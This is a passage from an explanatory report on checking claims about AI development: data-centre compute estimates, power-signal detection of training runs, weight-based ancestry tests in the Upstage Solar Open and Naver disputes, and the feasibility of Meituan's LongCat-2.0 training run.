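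*China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, an article by the Spanish technology site Xataka on Epoch's fuller report about the campus, gives 286 megawatts for the four buildings with dense cooling, compared with 304 for the substation and 230 for the backup generators. Taking 76% of 286 gives 217 megawatts, close to the 216 that Epoch projects once Building 2 opens. The substation and generators therefore support the estimate of what the buildings could run, but not the estimate of how full they are.

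Xataka also writes that Epoch AI used what it could see from the sky, not official data. But Epoch AI lists company disclosures among its sources, and its date for Building 2 relies on a local government announcement. Xataka's readers would think the estimate is more independent of Huawei and the Chinese authorities than it is.

Official figures for the district allow another rough check. ABC Color reports 146,000 petaflops of computing capacity for AI, where a petaflop is 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. Epoch's estimate for Huawei's campus alone is higher, at 160,000, but the two figures may use different units. Epoch counts 8-bit operations, and Chinese officials may count 16-bit ones, which chips typically perform at half the speed. If so, Huawei's campus would have about 80,000 petaflops, or 55% of the district's total. That is plausible for the district's largest AI site, but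 the check works only if the guess about the units is right.

A site visit would settle some of these doubts. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia*, which SemiAnalysis published on 7 November 2026, describes a different campus, though a reader might take it for confirmation of Epoch's report on Horinger, published a day earlier. Tom's Hardware identifies the site as Galaxy, which the company Envision is building in Ulanqab for two internet companies. The visitors stood in a 5-megawatt hall and saw its power system at work, so the visit is good evidence about Galaxy, but it provides almost no evidence about Huawei's buildings in Horinger.

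### Who uses the site, and for what

Tom's Hardware does not name the two internet companies, so its readers still don't know who will use the campus. Images are even less useful for identifying users. Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it or how much of it each user has, because the rental agreements are often secret. At Abilene, the images show cooling units and turbines, but it is known from announcements that Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. For another campus in Ulanqab, Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) says only that the chips are "possibly owned and used by ByteDance", the company behind TikTok.

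Images are also poor evidence of whether a site trains models or serves them. The operator of the VNET campus has described it as handling requests related to training. TechNode (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report, based on people familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at its own site in Inner Mongolia and use them only for inference. The two sites are in the same region and use chips from the same maker, and the evidence that their purposes differ comes only from what the operator and Bloomberg's sources have said.

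A working site may also be idle much of the time. ABC Color cites a Tencent estimate that Chinese computing centres use their GPUs less than 30% of the time on average. The estimates of compute by user in the previous section therefore need information about contracts or spending, which photographs don't provide.

### Training in the power signal

Training leaves a physical trace that inference lacks, which is a steady rhythm in power use. During pre-training, thousands of chips calculate at once, drawing a lot of power, and then exchange their results, drawing less. They repeat this about once a second. A site running inference handles requests of different lengths at different times, so its power use fluctuates irregularly.

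*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector for this rhythm. The main difficulty is that the rhythm drifts, so a test for one fixed frequency loses the signal. It drifts because every step waits for the slowest chip, and chips slow down when they overheat or the network is congested. The detector instead searches for the most likely path of the frequency over time, a technique also used in sonar and in searches for gravitational waves.

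They tested the detector on simulated data centres where one large job, either training or inference, took 90% of the peak power and smaller jobs ran in the background. In five-minute recordings, it caught at least 96% of the training runs when the operator did not try to hide them, and raised a false alarm in 1% of the inference cases. It needed a meter that took at least two readings a second.

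These rates give a likelihood ratio of 0.96 / 0.01, or 96. An alarm would raise the probability that a site was training from 10% to 91%. The ratio could be much lower in a real data centre, because Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a working site with many chips and chose the size of the fluctuations in their inference model themselves. The detector also responds to any load with a suitable cycle, even if it isn't training. If the false-alarm rate were 5% instead of 1%, the ratio would be about 19, and an alarm would raise the probability to 68%.

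The public can't use this method today, because it requires a power meter at the site that the operator doesn't control. Public figures on electricity are far too coarse. Memphis's utility announced in May 2025 that xAI was receiving 150 megawatts, but that figure doesn't show how power use changes from second to second. The method's likely users are governments that have agreed to inspect each other's data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes power meters among the sensors that such an agreement might rely on, and ranks satellite images and open-source information as less robust supplements.

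### How much finding nothing should count

Suppose a rumour says that Larkmoor has a secret data centre for training, and a reader gives it a 10% chance of being true. Researchers then search satellite images and permits and find nothing. How far the probability should fall depends on how likely the researchers were to find the site if it existed.

Let *p* be the probability before the search and *d* the probability that the search would find a real site. If the site exists, the search finds nothing with probability 1 − *d*. If it doesn't exist, the search certainly finds nothing, assuming that the researchers never mistake some other building for it. Then:

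probability after finding nothing = *p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.10 and *d* = 0.46, the top of the fraction is 0.10 × 0.54, or 0.054. The bottom is 0.054 + 0.90, or 0.954. The result is about 0.057.

| Chance of finding a real site | Likelihood ratio of finding nothing | Probability, from 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.100 |
| 15% | 0.85 | 0.086 |
| 46% | 0.54 | 0.057 |
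| 79% | 0.21 | 0.023 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.011 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.001 |

Finding nothing nearly rules out the rumour if the search would have found nine sites in ten, but it leaves more than half of the original probability if the search would have found about half of them. "No evidence of a secret site" could describe any row of the table, including the first, where nobody could have found anything.

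### Why coverage is not a detection rate

The 46% in the calculation is Epoch AI's estimate of how much of the world's AI computing capacity its database covers, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The figure is the compute at the listed sites divided by an estimate of all the compute in the world, not the chance that Epoch would find a given site.

How much we can infer from a site's absence from a database depends partly on the site's size. Suppose ten large sites hold 46% of all AI compute and 90 small ones hold the rest. A database listing only the ten large sites would cover 46% of the compute. Finding nothing in it would rule out a secret large site, but not a small one.

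A site may also be missing from Epoch's database because Epoch knew about it and chose not to study it. Epoch gives priority to large sites, and mostly includes only those that began operating in 2024 or later. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, make this point about an earlier version of the database, which by their calculation covered 15% of the world's AI chips. In a September 2026 update about expanding the project, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported covering 44% of world compute across 86 sites. The two percentages measure slightly different things, but much of the increase presumably came from extra research rather than from data centres becoming easier to see.

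The most important reason is that Epoch finds sites mainly through announcements and news, and the owners of most listed sites were happy for people to know about them. A secret site would have no press release, so the chance of finding it this way is probably well below 46%. An intelligence agency searching systematically with its own satellites and informants might do far better than Epoch, so coverage can't be used as *d* for either search.

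A more useful figure would be the chance of detecting a site of a given size. Koopmanschap and Barten, drawing on earlier work, put the limit of reliable detection by satellite at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100e. Below that, data centres are harder to tell from ordinary buildings, and there are many more buildings to check. Yet 10,000 H100s running at 30% of their peak 8-bit speed would take only about 19 days to perform as many operations as the pre-training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

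A second search helps less than it seems to, because it may miss the same sites as the first. Suppose a secret site, if one exists, is equally likely to be large or small, and each search finds 90% of large sites and 2% of small ones, an average of 46%. If two searches find nothing, treating them as independent, each with a 54% chance of missing the site, would lower the probability that a secret site exists from 0.10 to 0.031. The correct figure is 0.051, only slightly lower than after one search, because a site that the first search missed is probably small, and the second would probably miss it too.

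Another way to search is to count chips. By Koopmanschap and Barten's count, Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. (The total matches Epoch's figure in H100e, so the unit is probably H100e rather than chips.) Of the other 4.5 million, they attribute 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Most of these chips are probably in ordinary use, but there are enough of them to fill many sites at the 10-megawatt limit. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also prefer tracking chips to looking for secret buildings, because few companies make the chips and covert data centres may be hard to detect.

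A search result also applies only to the exact claim and date searched. If Larkmoor rents its chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do, a search for a Larkmoor building will find nothing however much Larkmoor is training. A missing permit is much stronger evidence in a county that puts all its permits online than in a country that publishes none. Search results go out of date quickly. Epoch's estimate for Horinger nearly doubled between June and August 2026, when a single building came into use.

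### When silence points to a secret

Silence can also be evidence of a secret project, if people would normally have been talking. The best-known case is that of Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist who helped discover in 1940 that uranium atoms sometimes split without any outside cause. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force, he visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded to the discovery. He found no papers on nuclear fission in the American journals, and the leading researchers in the field seemed to have stopped publishing. Flerov concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to argue for a Soviet one.

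He was right. American physicists had agreed in 1940 to hold back papers on fission, and by 1942 the United States was working on a bomb. The silence was informative because scientists had published around a hundred papers on fission in 1939, the year after its discovery, and groups in several countries were competing to be first. Without secrecy, some of those groups would almost certainly have kept publishing.

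Suppose the chance of finding no papers was 90% if there was a secret project and 5% if there wasn't. The silence then has a likelihood ratio of 18, enough to raise the probability of a project from 10% to 67%. But the 5% may be too low, because many physicists had moved to other war work, such as radar, and would have stopped publishing on fission anyway. If the true figure was 30%, the ratio would be only 3 and the probability 25%. Soviet spies had also reported in 1941 on British research into a bomb, so Flerov's letter was not the only evidence. People also remember this inference because it was correct, and there is no record of how often similar silences meant nothing.

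Today's AI companies keep quiet about ordinary training runs too, so silence or a missing FLOP count is almost no evidence of a secret run. A closer parallel to Flerov's case would be several competing laboratories publishing every month on a narrow research topic, then all stopping at about the same time.

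## Evidence in the model itself about who trained it

A finished model can sometimes show whether a company started from somebody else's model, which a photograph of a data centre can't. When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can compare them with those of other models. If the weights are secret, outsiders can still look for clues in the model's answers.

### The clues and their strength

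The simplest approach is to ask a model what it is, but the answer is weak evidence because a language model has no access to a record of its own training. It gives whatever name its training text makes likely, or the name that the operator put in its instructions. DeepSeek-V3 sometimes called itself ChatGPT, probably because its training data included text that ChatGPT had written. Such text is common on the web, so a model can pick up the name even if its developer never used ChatGPT.

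Released files contain somewhat better clues. The configuration file gives the number of layers and their sizes, and the tokenizer file lists every token in the model's vocabulary. But developers often reuse public designs, so a matching configuration can't establish ancestry. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, compared 21 models that all had the architecture of Meta's Llama 7B, and 141 of the 210 possible pairs were unrelated. They chose which models to compare, so the proportion doesn't show how common unrelated pairs are in general. A developer can also take another company's tokenizer and train new weights, or replace the tokenizer and keep most of the weights.

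| Clue | Access needed | What else could cause a match | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name a model gives | A few questions | Training text from another model, or the operator's instructions | Weak |
| Configuration file | Released files | A popular public design | Weak |
| Tokenizer | Released files | Reuse of the tokenizer alone, or similar training text | Weak to moderate |
| Output style | Many questions | Training on another model's answers | Moderate |
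| Weights | The weights of both models | Very little, if the test allows for what all models have in common | Strong |

### Training on another model's outputs

Output style includes the phrases a model uses often, the way it lays out answers, and the requests it refuses. Two models from the same company often have similar styles, but so do two models linked by distillation, in which a developer collects answers from one model, the teacher, and trains another, the student, to reproduce them. The student picks up the teacher's habits and mistakes, and sometimes gives the teacher's name as its own. Shared errors are normally a good sign of copying, but in this case they show only that text from one model ended up in the other's training data. The student's developer may still have trained its weights from a random starting point.

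Dong-Ilbo's *위기에 더욱 빛난 ‘업스테이지’, 표절 의혹의 전말과 시사점에 대하여* (2026) describes an early dispute of this kind, in which the Google researcher Jacob Devlin resigned in early 2023 after raising concerns that the company was training its Bard chatbot on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Google denied this, but even if Devlin was right, Google would still have trained Bard.

Suppose an anonymous model appears on a public testing site, and its style closely matches that of Larkmoor's models. The made-up figures below give the chance of such a match under three explanations.

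| Who trained the anonymous model | Probability before | Chance of a close match | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkmoor | 20% | 80% | 63% |
| A rival that used Larkmoor's outputs | 20% | 40% | 32% |
| A developer with no connection to Larkmoor | 60% | 2% | 5% |

The match almost rules out an unconnected developer, but it is only twice as likely if Larkmoor trained the model as it is if the imitator did. More samples of the model's writing would not help much in telling those two apart, because a good imitator would match those too.

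Two methods from 2026 make output comparisons more systematic. *Stemma* (2026) needs only query access to a model, so it can test models whose weights are secret. It looks for fine-grained patterns in how a model divides inputs between possible responses, because models derived from another often inherit its patterns. *TokenPrint* (2026) maps similarities between models using 250 short computations on each. It works even when two models share no weights, so high similarity can't establish a common ancestor. The paper proposes using it to generate hypotheses about ancestry for more targeted tests.

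### A test for independent training

Zhu and colleagues compare two models' weights directly. Their null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, is that the weights are statistically independent because each model's training began from a separate set of random numbers. By this definition, two models are independent even if their developers used the same data or one model learned from the other's outputs.

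The test relies on the order of units within a layer being arbitrary. A layer contains thousands of units, each with its own weights, and anyone can shuffle them, along with their connections, without changing the model's answers. If two developers start from separate random weights, there is no reason for unit 17 in one model to resemble unit 17 in the other. Fine-tuning changes the weights slightly but leaves the units in place.

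1. Take the same layer from both models and measure how similar each unit in one is to each unit in the other.
2. Pair the units off so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between the positions of the paired units. This is the test statistic. It is 1 if every unit pairs with the unit in the same position, and close to 0 if the pairing looks random.
4. Convert the correlation into a p-value, the chance of a correlation at least that high if the models were independent.
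5. Combine the p-values from all the layers.

With a layer of only five units, the pairings might look like this.

| Unit in the first model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its partner in a fine-tuned copy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0.9 |
| Its partner in an unrelated model | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | −0.3 |

The correlation is 1 − 6*D* / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of units and *D* is the sum of the squared differences in position. For the fine-tuned copy, *D* is 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. Of the 120 possible orders of five units, five have a correlation of 0.9 or more, so the p-value is about 0.04. With thousands of units and dozens of layers, the p-value can be extremely small.

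The test correctly identified all 69 related pairs among the 21 models. When Zhu and colleagues compared Llama 2 with its descendants, the p-values were too small for the computer to represent (below about 10<sup>−308</sup>). One descendant, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens. For four models unrelated to Llama 2, the p-values from the weights were between 0.16 and 0.60. The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2.

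Comparing outputs worked much worse on the same models. Code Llama descends from Llama 2, but its next-token predictions differed more from Llama 2's than those of Amber, an unrelated model, did.

Zhu and colleagues also checked whether the test would wrongly link two models that had been trained independently but in the same way. They trained two models on the same dataset with the same architecture, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. The main weight test gave p-values between 0.64 and 0.82 at four points in training, so it found no sign of a relationship.

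The test needs the full weights of both models, which must have the same architecture. A developer can also evade it easily by shuffling the units after fine-tuning, which destroys the match in position. A second version still works if the units are shuffled. In many language models, each unit multiplies two numbers that come from separate sets of weights, so anyone who shuffles one set has to shuffle the other in the same way. The second version pairs the units twice, once using each set, and checks whether the pairings agree. It still detected descendants after Zhu and colleagues had retrained individual layers from scratch. It also works on models of different sizes, and it identified the layers of Llama 3.1-8B that Meta had probably used to start the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. Its results behaved like p-values on the 141 unrelated pairs, but there is no proof that they always will.

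A tiny p-value is very strong evidence of common ancestry, and the main remaining doubt is whether the tester had the right files. A high p-value is weaker evidence of independence, because someone may have disguised the copy.

Testing now requires less data. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, note that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, have no parent model listed. Their tool samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a model's weights instead of downloading the full 15 gigabytes of a typical small model. It compares the sample with a database of well-known models and returns either a verdict with a probability or no verdict. It can also estimate the recipe for a merged model, a weighted mixture of several parents. In one case, its estimates were within 0.011 of the published proportions.

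Training gives even unrelated models some of the same structure. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) subtract this common structure and compare what is left. On small test models, their score perfectly separated fine-tuned, compressed and pruned descendants from independent and distilled models. It also correctly classified ten public models, three as related to Llama 2 and seven as unrelated. That is a small sample, and the method works only on models with compatible designs.

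### The accusation against Solar Open

In January 2026, a failure to allow for this common structure led to a public accusation against the South Korean start-up Upstage. Upstage had released Solar Open 100B on 30 December 2025 as its entry in a state-funded project to develop Korean models. The project's five teams were supposed to train their models from scratch, and the government was about to eliminate at least one team.

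Seok-hyun Ko, chief executive of another start-up, Sionic AI, then claimed that Upstage had copied and fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Dong-A Ilbo dates his post to 31 December, but ZDNet Korea's *뿔난 업스테이지, '솔라 오픈 100B' 中 모델 파생 의혹에 공개 검증 '맞불'*, published during the dispute, says it appeared at about 1 p.m. on 1 January, which is probably right.

Ko's main evidence came from the models' LayerNorm weights, which control the scale of the signals passing through each layer. He reported a cosine similarity of 0.989 between the two models, and said that independent models would score about 0.38. Cosine similarity treats two lists of numbers as arrows and measures how nearly they point in the same direction:

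cosine similarity = (sum of *a* × *b*) / (length of A × length of B)

Here *a* and *b* are matching entries in lists A and B, and the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The score is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

LayerNorm weights usually start at 1 and stay positive, so the arrows for any two models point in roughly the same direction. Take two short lists with unrelated patterns:

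- A: 0.9, 1.1, 0.9, 1.1
- B: 0.9, 0.9, 1.1, 1.1

The products add up to 4.00, and each list has a squared length of 4.04, so the cosine similarity is 4.00 / 4.04, or 0.99. The Pearson correlation subtracts each list's average before making the same comparison. This leaves −0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1, whose products add up to zero, so the correlation is 0.

If the entries of two unrelated lists typically vary by a fraction *s* of their average, the cosine similarity is about 1 / (1 + *s*²). A variation of 10% gives a similarity of 0.99, and 25% gives 0.94.

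Ko had compared Solar and GLM with each other and with other layers of the same models, but he also needed to compare them with an unrelated model. Sionic AI's later re-analysis, *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, added Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE as the unrelated model and INTELLECT-3, a fine-tuned version of GLM-4.5-Air, as a real descendant. The table gives the results for the layer with the highest cosine similarity in each pair.

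| Pair | Relationship | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM | In dispute | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | Parent and descendant | About 1.00 | About 1.00 |
| Phi and Solar | None | About 0.99 | 0.01 to 0.02 |
| Phi and GLM | None | About 0.99 | 0.01 to 0.02 |

A cosine similarity of 0.99 is about as likely for unrelated models as for related ones, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Pearson correlation clearly separates related pairs from unrelated ones, and Solar and GLM fall among the unrelated pairs. Matching layers also had an average cosine similarity of 0.950, barely higher than the 0.940 for layers in different positions.

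Kukmin Ilbo's *업스테이지 ‘중국 AI 모델 복사’ 주장에 “검증하겠다”* (2026) reported that part of Solar was "96.8% identical" to the Chinese model. That figure was probably another cosine similarity, in which case it did not mean that 96.8% of the weights matched. The newspaper also quoted a statistician, Lim Sung-bin of Korea University, who suggested checking whether unusually large or small weights appeared in the same positions.

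### What Upstage showed

On 2 January, Upstage's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, presented three kinds of the company's training records to about 70 people from industry and government, while about 2,000 watched online, according to Digital Today.

- **Checkpoints**, which are copies of the weights that the developer saves during training.
- **The loss curve**, which tracks how badly the model predicts the next token. A model with random weights gives all of Solar's 196,000 tokens roughly equal chances, which means a loss of about 12.2 (the natural logarithm of 196,000). Training then brings it down.
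- **The count of tokens processed**, which rose steadily, with no sign that Upstage had switched to another model partway through.

These records came from Upstage, and a loss curve alone would be easy to fake. A company that kept GLM's inner layers but replaced its tokenizer might also start with a high loss, though the loss would probably fall unusually fast. Checkpoints are better evidence because it would be hard to fabricate a series that moves plausibly from random weights to the released ones, and anyone with the files could test whether each checkpoint was trained from the one before.

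Kim also answered a claim that Upstage had taken GLM's tokenizer, which has about 151,000 tokens, and added 45,000 more. If it had, Solar's vocabulary should include all 151,000, which would make up 77% of it. Kim said the two vocabularies shared only about 80,000 tokens, or 41% of Solar's. Both tokenizers are public, so outsiders can check this.

One of his arguments was much weaker. He pointed out that the LayerNorm weights make up only about 0.0004% of the model, and concluded that the other 99.9996% was completely different from other models. But Ko compared only the LayerNorm weights, so the comparison provided no evidence about whether the rest was different.

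Kim conceded that Upstage had used some open-source code from Hugging Face for running the model, and had corrected the licence notice only after the dispute began. He also said that an earlier model, Solar Pro 2, had started from a Mistral model and did not count as trained from scratch. That admission makes his denial about Solar Open a little more believable.

Ko apologised on 3 January. SBS's *'업스테이지 도용 주장' 사이오닉AI 사과* (2026) quotes him as accepting that the cosine similarity of LayerNorm weights was not enough to show that two models shared weights. His company, Sionic AI, had good reason to defend the original accusation, so its re-analysis is strong evidence against it. In the re-analysis, the company still cautions that LayerNorm weights alone can't settle the question and recommends testing more of the model. The re-analysis, the checkpoints and the vocabulary together make copying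 from GLM very unlikely.

### Two cases that ended in admissions

Days later, a similar accusation against another team in the project proved correct. Critics said part of a Naver Cloud model closely matched one of Alibaba's Qwen models, this time on both cosine similarity and Pearson correlation. Segye Ilbo's *프롬 스크래치 논란…네이버 "전략적 채택 사항"* reports that Naver admitted using an outside vision encoder, the component that turns images into signals the language model can process. Naver maintained that it had developed the core language model entirely by itself.

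The match was good evidence about the encoder but almost none about the rest of the model. The encoder made up about 12% of the parameters, according to The Asia Business Daily's *네이버클라우드, AI 모델 '독자성' 논란에 "자체 기술로 교체 가능"* (2026). Naver failed the project's first evaluation that month and later developed its own encoder, as ZDNet Korea reported. Upstage passed, but the evaluation covered more than the models' origins, so Upstage's pass adds little to the evidence about Solar.

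Cursor's Composer 2 shows that outsiders can find useful evidence without a model's weights. They had only the references to Kimi, and a name can appear in software for many reasons. But the references gave people grounds to question Cursor, and its admission was much stronger evidence.

### Which model came first

Suppose a weight test links a Larkmoor model to one from a rival, Ferncliff. Larkmoor may have started from Ferncliff's model, Ferncliff may have started from Larkmoor's, or both may have started from a third company's. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't distinguish a parent and its descendant from two models with a common ancestor. Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation can't either, because they give the same result whichever model comes first.

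The weights sometimes contain hints about which model was derived from which. If a small model's layers match a selection of a larger model's layers, the developer probably cut the larger one down, though developers sometimes build large models by expanding small ones. If a model is an even mixture of two others, it is more likely that it was made from them than that they were made from it.

Otherwise, only dated evidence can show which model came first. Release dates help, but Larkmoor could have trained its model first and released it second, for example if Ferncliff published a stolen copy before Larkmoor was ready. Early checkpoints are more useful, because if Larkmoor did the original training, its checkpoints should go back to random weights, while Ferncliff's should start with a model that already works.

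## Checking whether a claimed training run is feasible

A model's weights don't record how many chips its developer used or how long training took. If the developer publishes those figures, outsiders can at least check whether that many chips could have done the work in that time.

### Two estimates of training compute

One estimate starts from the model:

training compute = 6 × active parameters × tokens

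Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for its model database, derives the factor of 6 from the steps of training. To process a token, the model multiplies each active parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. Training then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. The formula leaves out some smaller tasks, such as comparing tokens with each other and routing them to experts, so it slightly underestimates the total.

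The other estimate starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is typically twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Utilisation is the share of peak speed used for the model's calculations. The rest is lost while chips wait for data from memory or from each other. Epoch gives 30% to 50% as typical utilisation for large runs.

One of Epoch's examples is ImageGPT, an image model from 2020 that took roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, which has a peak speed of 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Epoch had to assume both the 16-bit format and a utilisation of 30%:

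2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 125 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP

Because developers often leave out utilisation, Epoch prefers to count the model's operations when it has enough detail.

Readers can check the two estimates against each other when a developer publishes the inputs for both. The "DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report" gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which imply about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Spread over the 2,664,000 H800 hours of pre-training, that is about 343 trillion useful operations per second for each chip. This is a utilisation of 35% against the H800's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion, or 17% against its 8-bit peak. DeepSeek did much of the work in 8-bit numbers, so the fairest figure is somewhere in between, and any utilisation in that range is achievable. A utilisation above 100% would have proved that at least one input was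 wrong, and 2% would have suggested that DeepSeek had counted hours that didn't go into this run.

An analyst who doesn't know the utilisation can always pick a value that makes the two estimates agree, but agreement reached this way doesn't test the claim.

### Meituan's LongCat-2.0

Meituan, a Chinese food delivery and local services company, announced LongCat-2.0 on 30 June 2026. Its model card (the summary page that accompanies a model), *LongCat-2.0*, describes a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which about 48 billion are active for each token. According to the card, Meituan trained the model on more than 35 trillion tokens using "AI ASIC superpods". An ASIC is a chip designed for one kind of work, and a superpod is a group of machines joined by fast connections. Nugraha (2026), in *LongCat 2.0*, quotes the chip count from Meituan's launch post as "over 50K".

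The first formula gives:

6 × 48 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 35 × 10<sup>12</sup> = 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

That is about the same as for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Someone who used all 1.6 trillion parameters by mistake would get 3.4 × 10<sup>26</sup>, which is 33 times too high.

Cunningham estimates that this work would take about 1.7 million chip-days on the kind of chip Meituan probably used. Spread over 50,000 chips, that is 34 days. (Cunningham's article gives 33, probably because of rounding.)

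The article doesn't give the peak speed behind this estimate. Cunningham's main candidate is Huawei's Ascend 910B, which has a commonly quoted peak of about 320 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At that peak speed and 30% utilisation, 50,000 chips would finish the run in 24 days if they never stopped. Failures and restarts interrupt large clusters, and Cunningham assumes they make progress 40% to 75% of the time. The table shows how many days the run would take under different assumptions.

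| Utilisation | No time lost | Progress 75% of the time | Progress 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36 | 49 | 91 |
| 30% | 24 | 32 | 61 |
| 40% | 18 | 24 | 46 |

With a 320-trillion peak and 30% utilisation, a 34-day run would have to make progress about 71% of the time, which is near the optimistic end of Cunningham's range. Meituan's *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) reports 98.48% availability for an earlier run, which pre-trained a 560-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens within 30 days. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because a cluster can be available and still lose work, and the earlier run may have used different chips.

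### Comparing the result with Meituan's account

Cunningham notes that Meituan didn't disclose the exact duration, utilisation or failure rate. *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a summary of the launch post written by the browser company Tabbit, says the run took "more than a month", which fits 34 days. BestHub's *Beyond DeepSeek V4* mentions a 30-day training cycle, which could be the same duration rounded or a figure taken from the report on LongCat-Flash.

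Meituan's figure for chip time is more informative. A version of the model card from before the weights were released gives "millions of accelerator-hours", while Nugraha quotes the card as giving "millions of accelerator-days". The second formula can help show which unit is right. If pre-training had taken 5 million hours, each chip would have had to do 560 trillion useful operations per second, 75% more than the 910B's peak. Even 10 million hours would require 88% utilisation. The estimate of 1.7 million days is about 41 million hours, so "hours" is right only if "millions" can mean tens of millions. Meituan probably wrote "hours" by mistake and later corrected it to "days".

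Nugraha found another inconsistency in the launch post, which refers both to "over 50K AI ASICs" and to "tens of thousands of AI ASIC superpods", each with up to 48 machines. If each machine held eight chips, 20,000 full superpods would contain 7.7 million chips, enough to finish the run in about five hours. Meituan presumably meant tens of thousands of chips.

### Which chip had too little memory?

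Meituan didn't name the chip's maker, but it said its accelerators had "significantly less per-device memory than an H800 (80 GB)" and that memory was the main bottleneck. Cunningham uses these details to eliminate candidates.

| Huawei chip | Memory | Less than 80 GB? |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 64 GB | Yes |
| Ascend 910C | 128 GB | No |
| Ascend 950 series | 112 to 144 GB | No |

That leaves the 910B, or a similar chip from another Chinese company. Tabbit reports that the launch post acknowledges HCCL, Huawei's software for communication between chips. This suggests that the chip is Huawei's. Users who noticed the acknowledgment guessed that it was the 910C, but that chip's 128 GB of memory seems to rule it out.

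Meituan may still have used the 910C. This chip consists of two processors in one package, each with half of the memory, and software can list them as two devices with 64 GB each. The memory limit counts strongly against the 950 series, but it excludes the 910C only if "device" means a whole chip. Meituan's superpods also hold up to 48 machines, which with eight 910Cs each would make up to 384 chips, the number in Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system. If Meituan counted each half of a 910C as a chip, it used about 25,000 910Cs. The estimate of 34 days would hardly change, because half a 910C is roughly as fast as a 910B.

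Meituan's English launch post is less clear than the news coverage about whether the chips were Chinese. Nugraha points out that the post never uses the words "domestic" or "Chinese", and mentions Nvidia only for comparison. The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* quotes the company as referring to "domestic computing clusters", perhaps from a Chinese version of the announcement. TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6 trillion parameter LLM* states that no Nvidia hardware was used in pre-training. By far the most likely reading is that the chips were Chinese, since few companies outside China would sell Meituan 50,000 AI chips that weren't Nvidia's.

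### Coherence and corroboration

Most of the numbers in the calculation come from Meituan or from Huawei.

| Input | Root source | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 trillion parameters | Meituan | Yes, from the released weights |
| 48 billion active parameters | Meituan | Mostly, from the released architecture |
| 35 trillion tokens | Meituan | No |
| 50,000 chips | Meituan | No |
| Type of chip | Cunningham's inference from Meituan's remark about memory | No |
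| Peak speed | Huawei, if the chip is an Ascend | Yes, by testing one |
| 30% utilisation | Huawei, from training its own Pangu Ultra on about 6,000 chips | Not for this run |
| Share of time making progress | Cunningham's assumption | No |

The size of the weight files supports Meituan's claim about the size of the model. Nugraha reports that the full-precision weights take up 3.55 terabytes. At two bytes per parameter, that is about 1.78 trillion parameters, slightly more than Meituan claims, perhaps because the files include extra components.

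The rest of the calculation tests whether the parts of Meituan's account are consistent with each other and with what people know about the hardware. Even if they are, corroborating the account would require evidence that doesn't depend on what Meituan has already said, such as an audited filing that showed it buying or leasing the chips.

The 30% utilisation figure doesn't fill that gap. Huawei, which sells the chips, measured it on a different model with about an eighth as many chips as the claimed run. Larger clusters usually lose more time to communication.

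A cluster of 10,000 H800s would also complete 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about 34 days at the 35% utilisation calculated for DeepSeek-V3 from the 16-bit peak. There is no sign that Meituan used one, but the calculation can't rule it out.

How strongly a successful feasibility check supports a claim depends on how carefully someone would have prepared a false one. Suppose 95% of true claims pass, and the rest fail because of honest mistakes such as writing "hours" instead of "days". A careless false claim might pass 30% of the time, and one by an engineer who had done the multiplication first might pass 90%. The table uses these invented figures and starts from a 50% chance that the claim is true.

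| Author of a false account | Likelihood ratio if it passes | Probability after passing | Likelihood ratio if it fails | Probability after failing |
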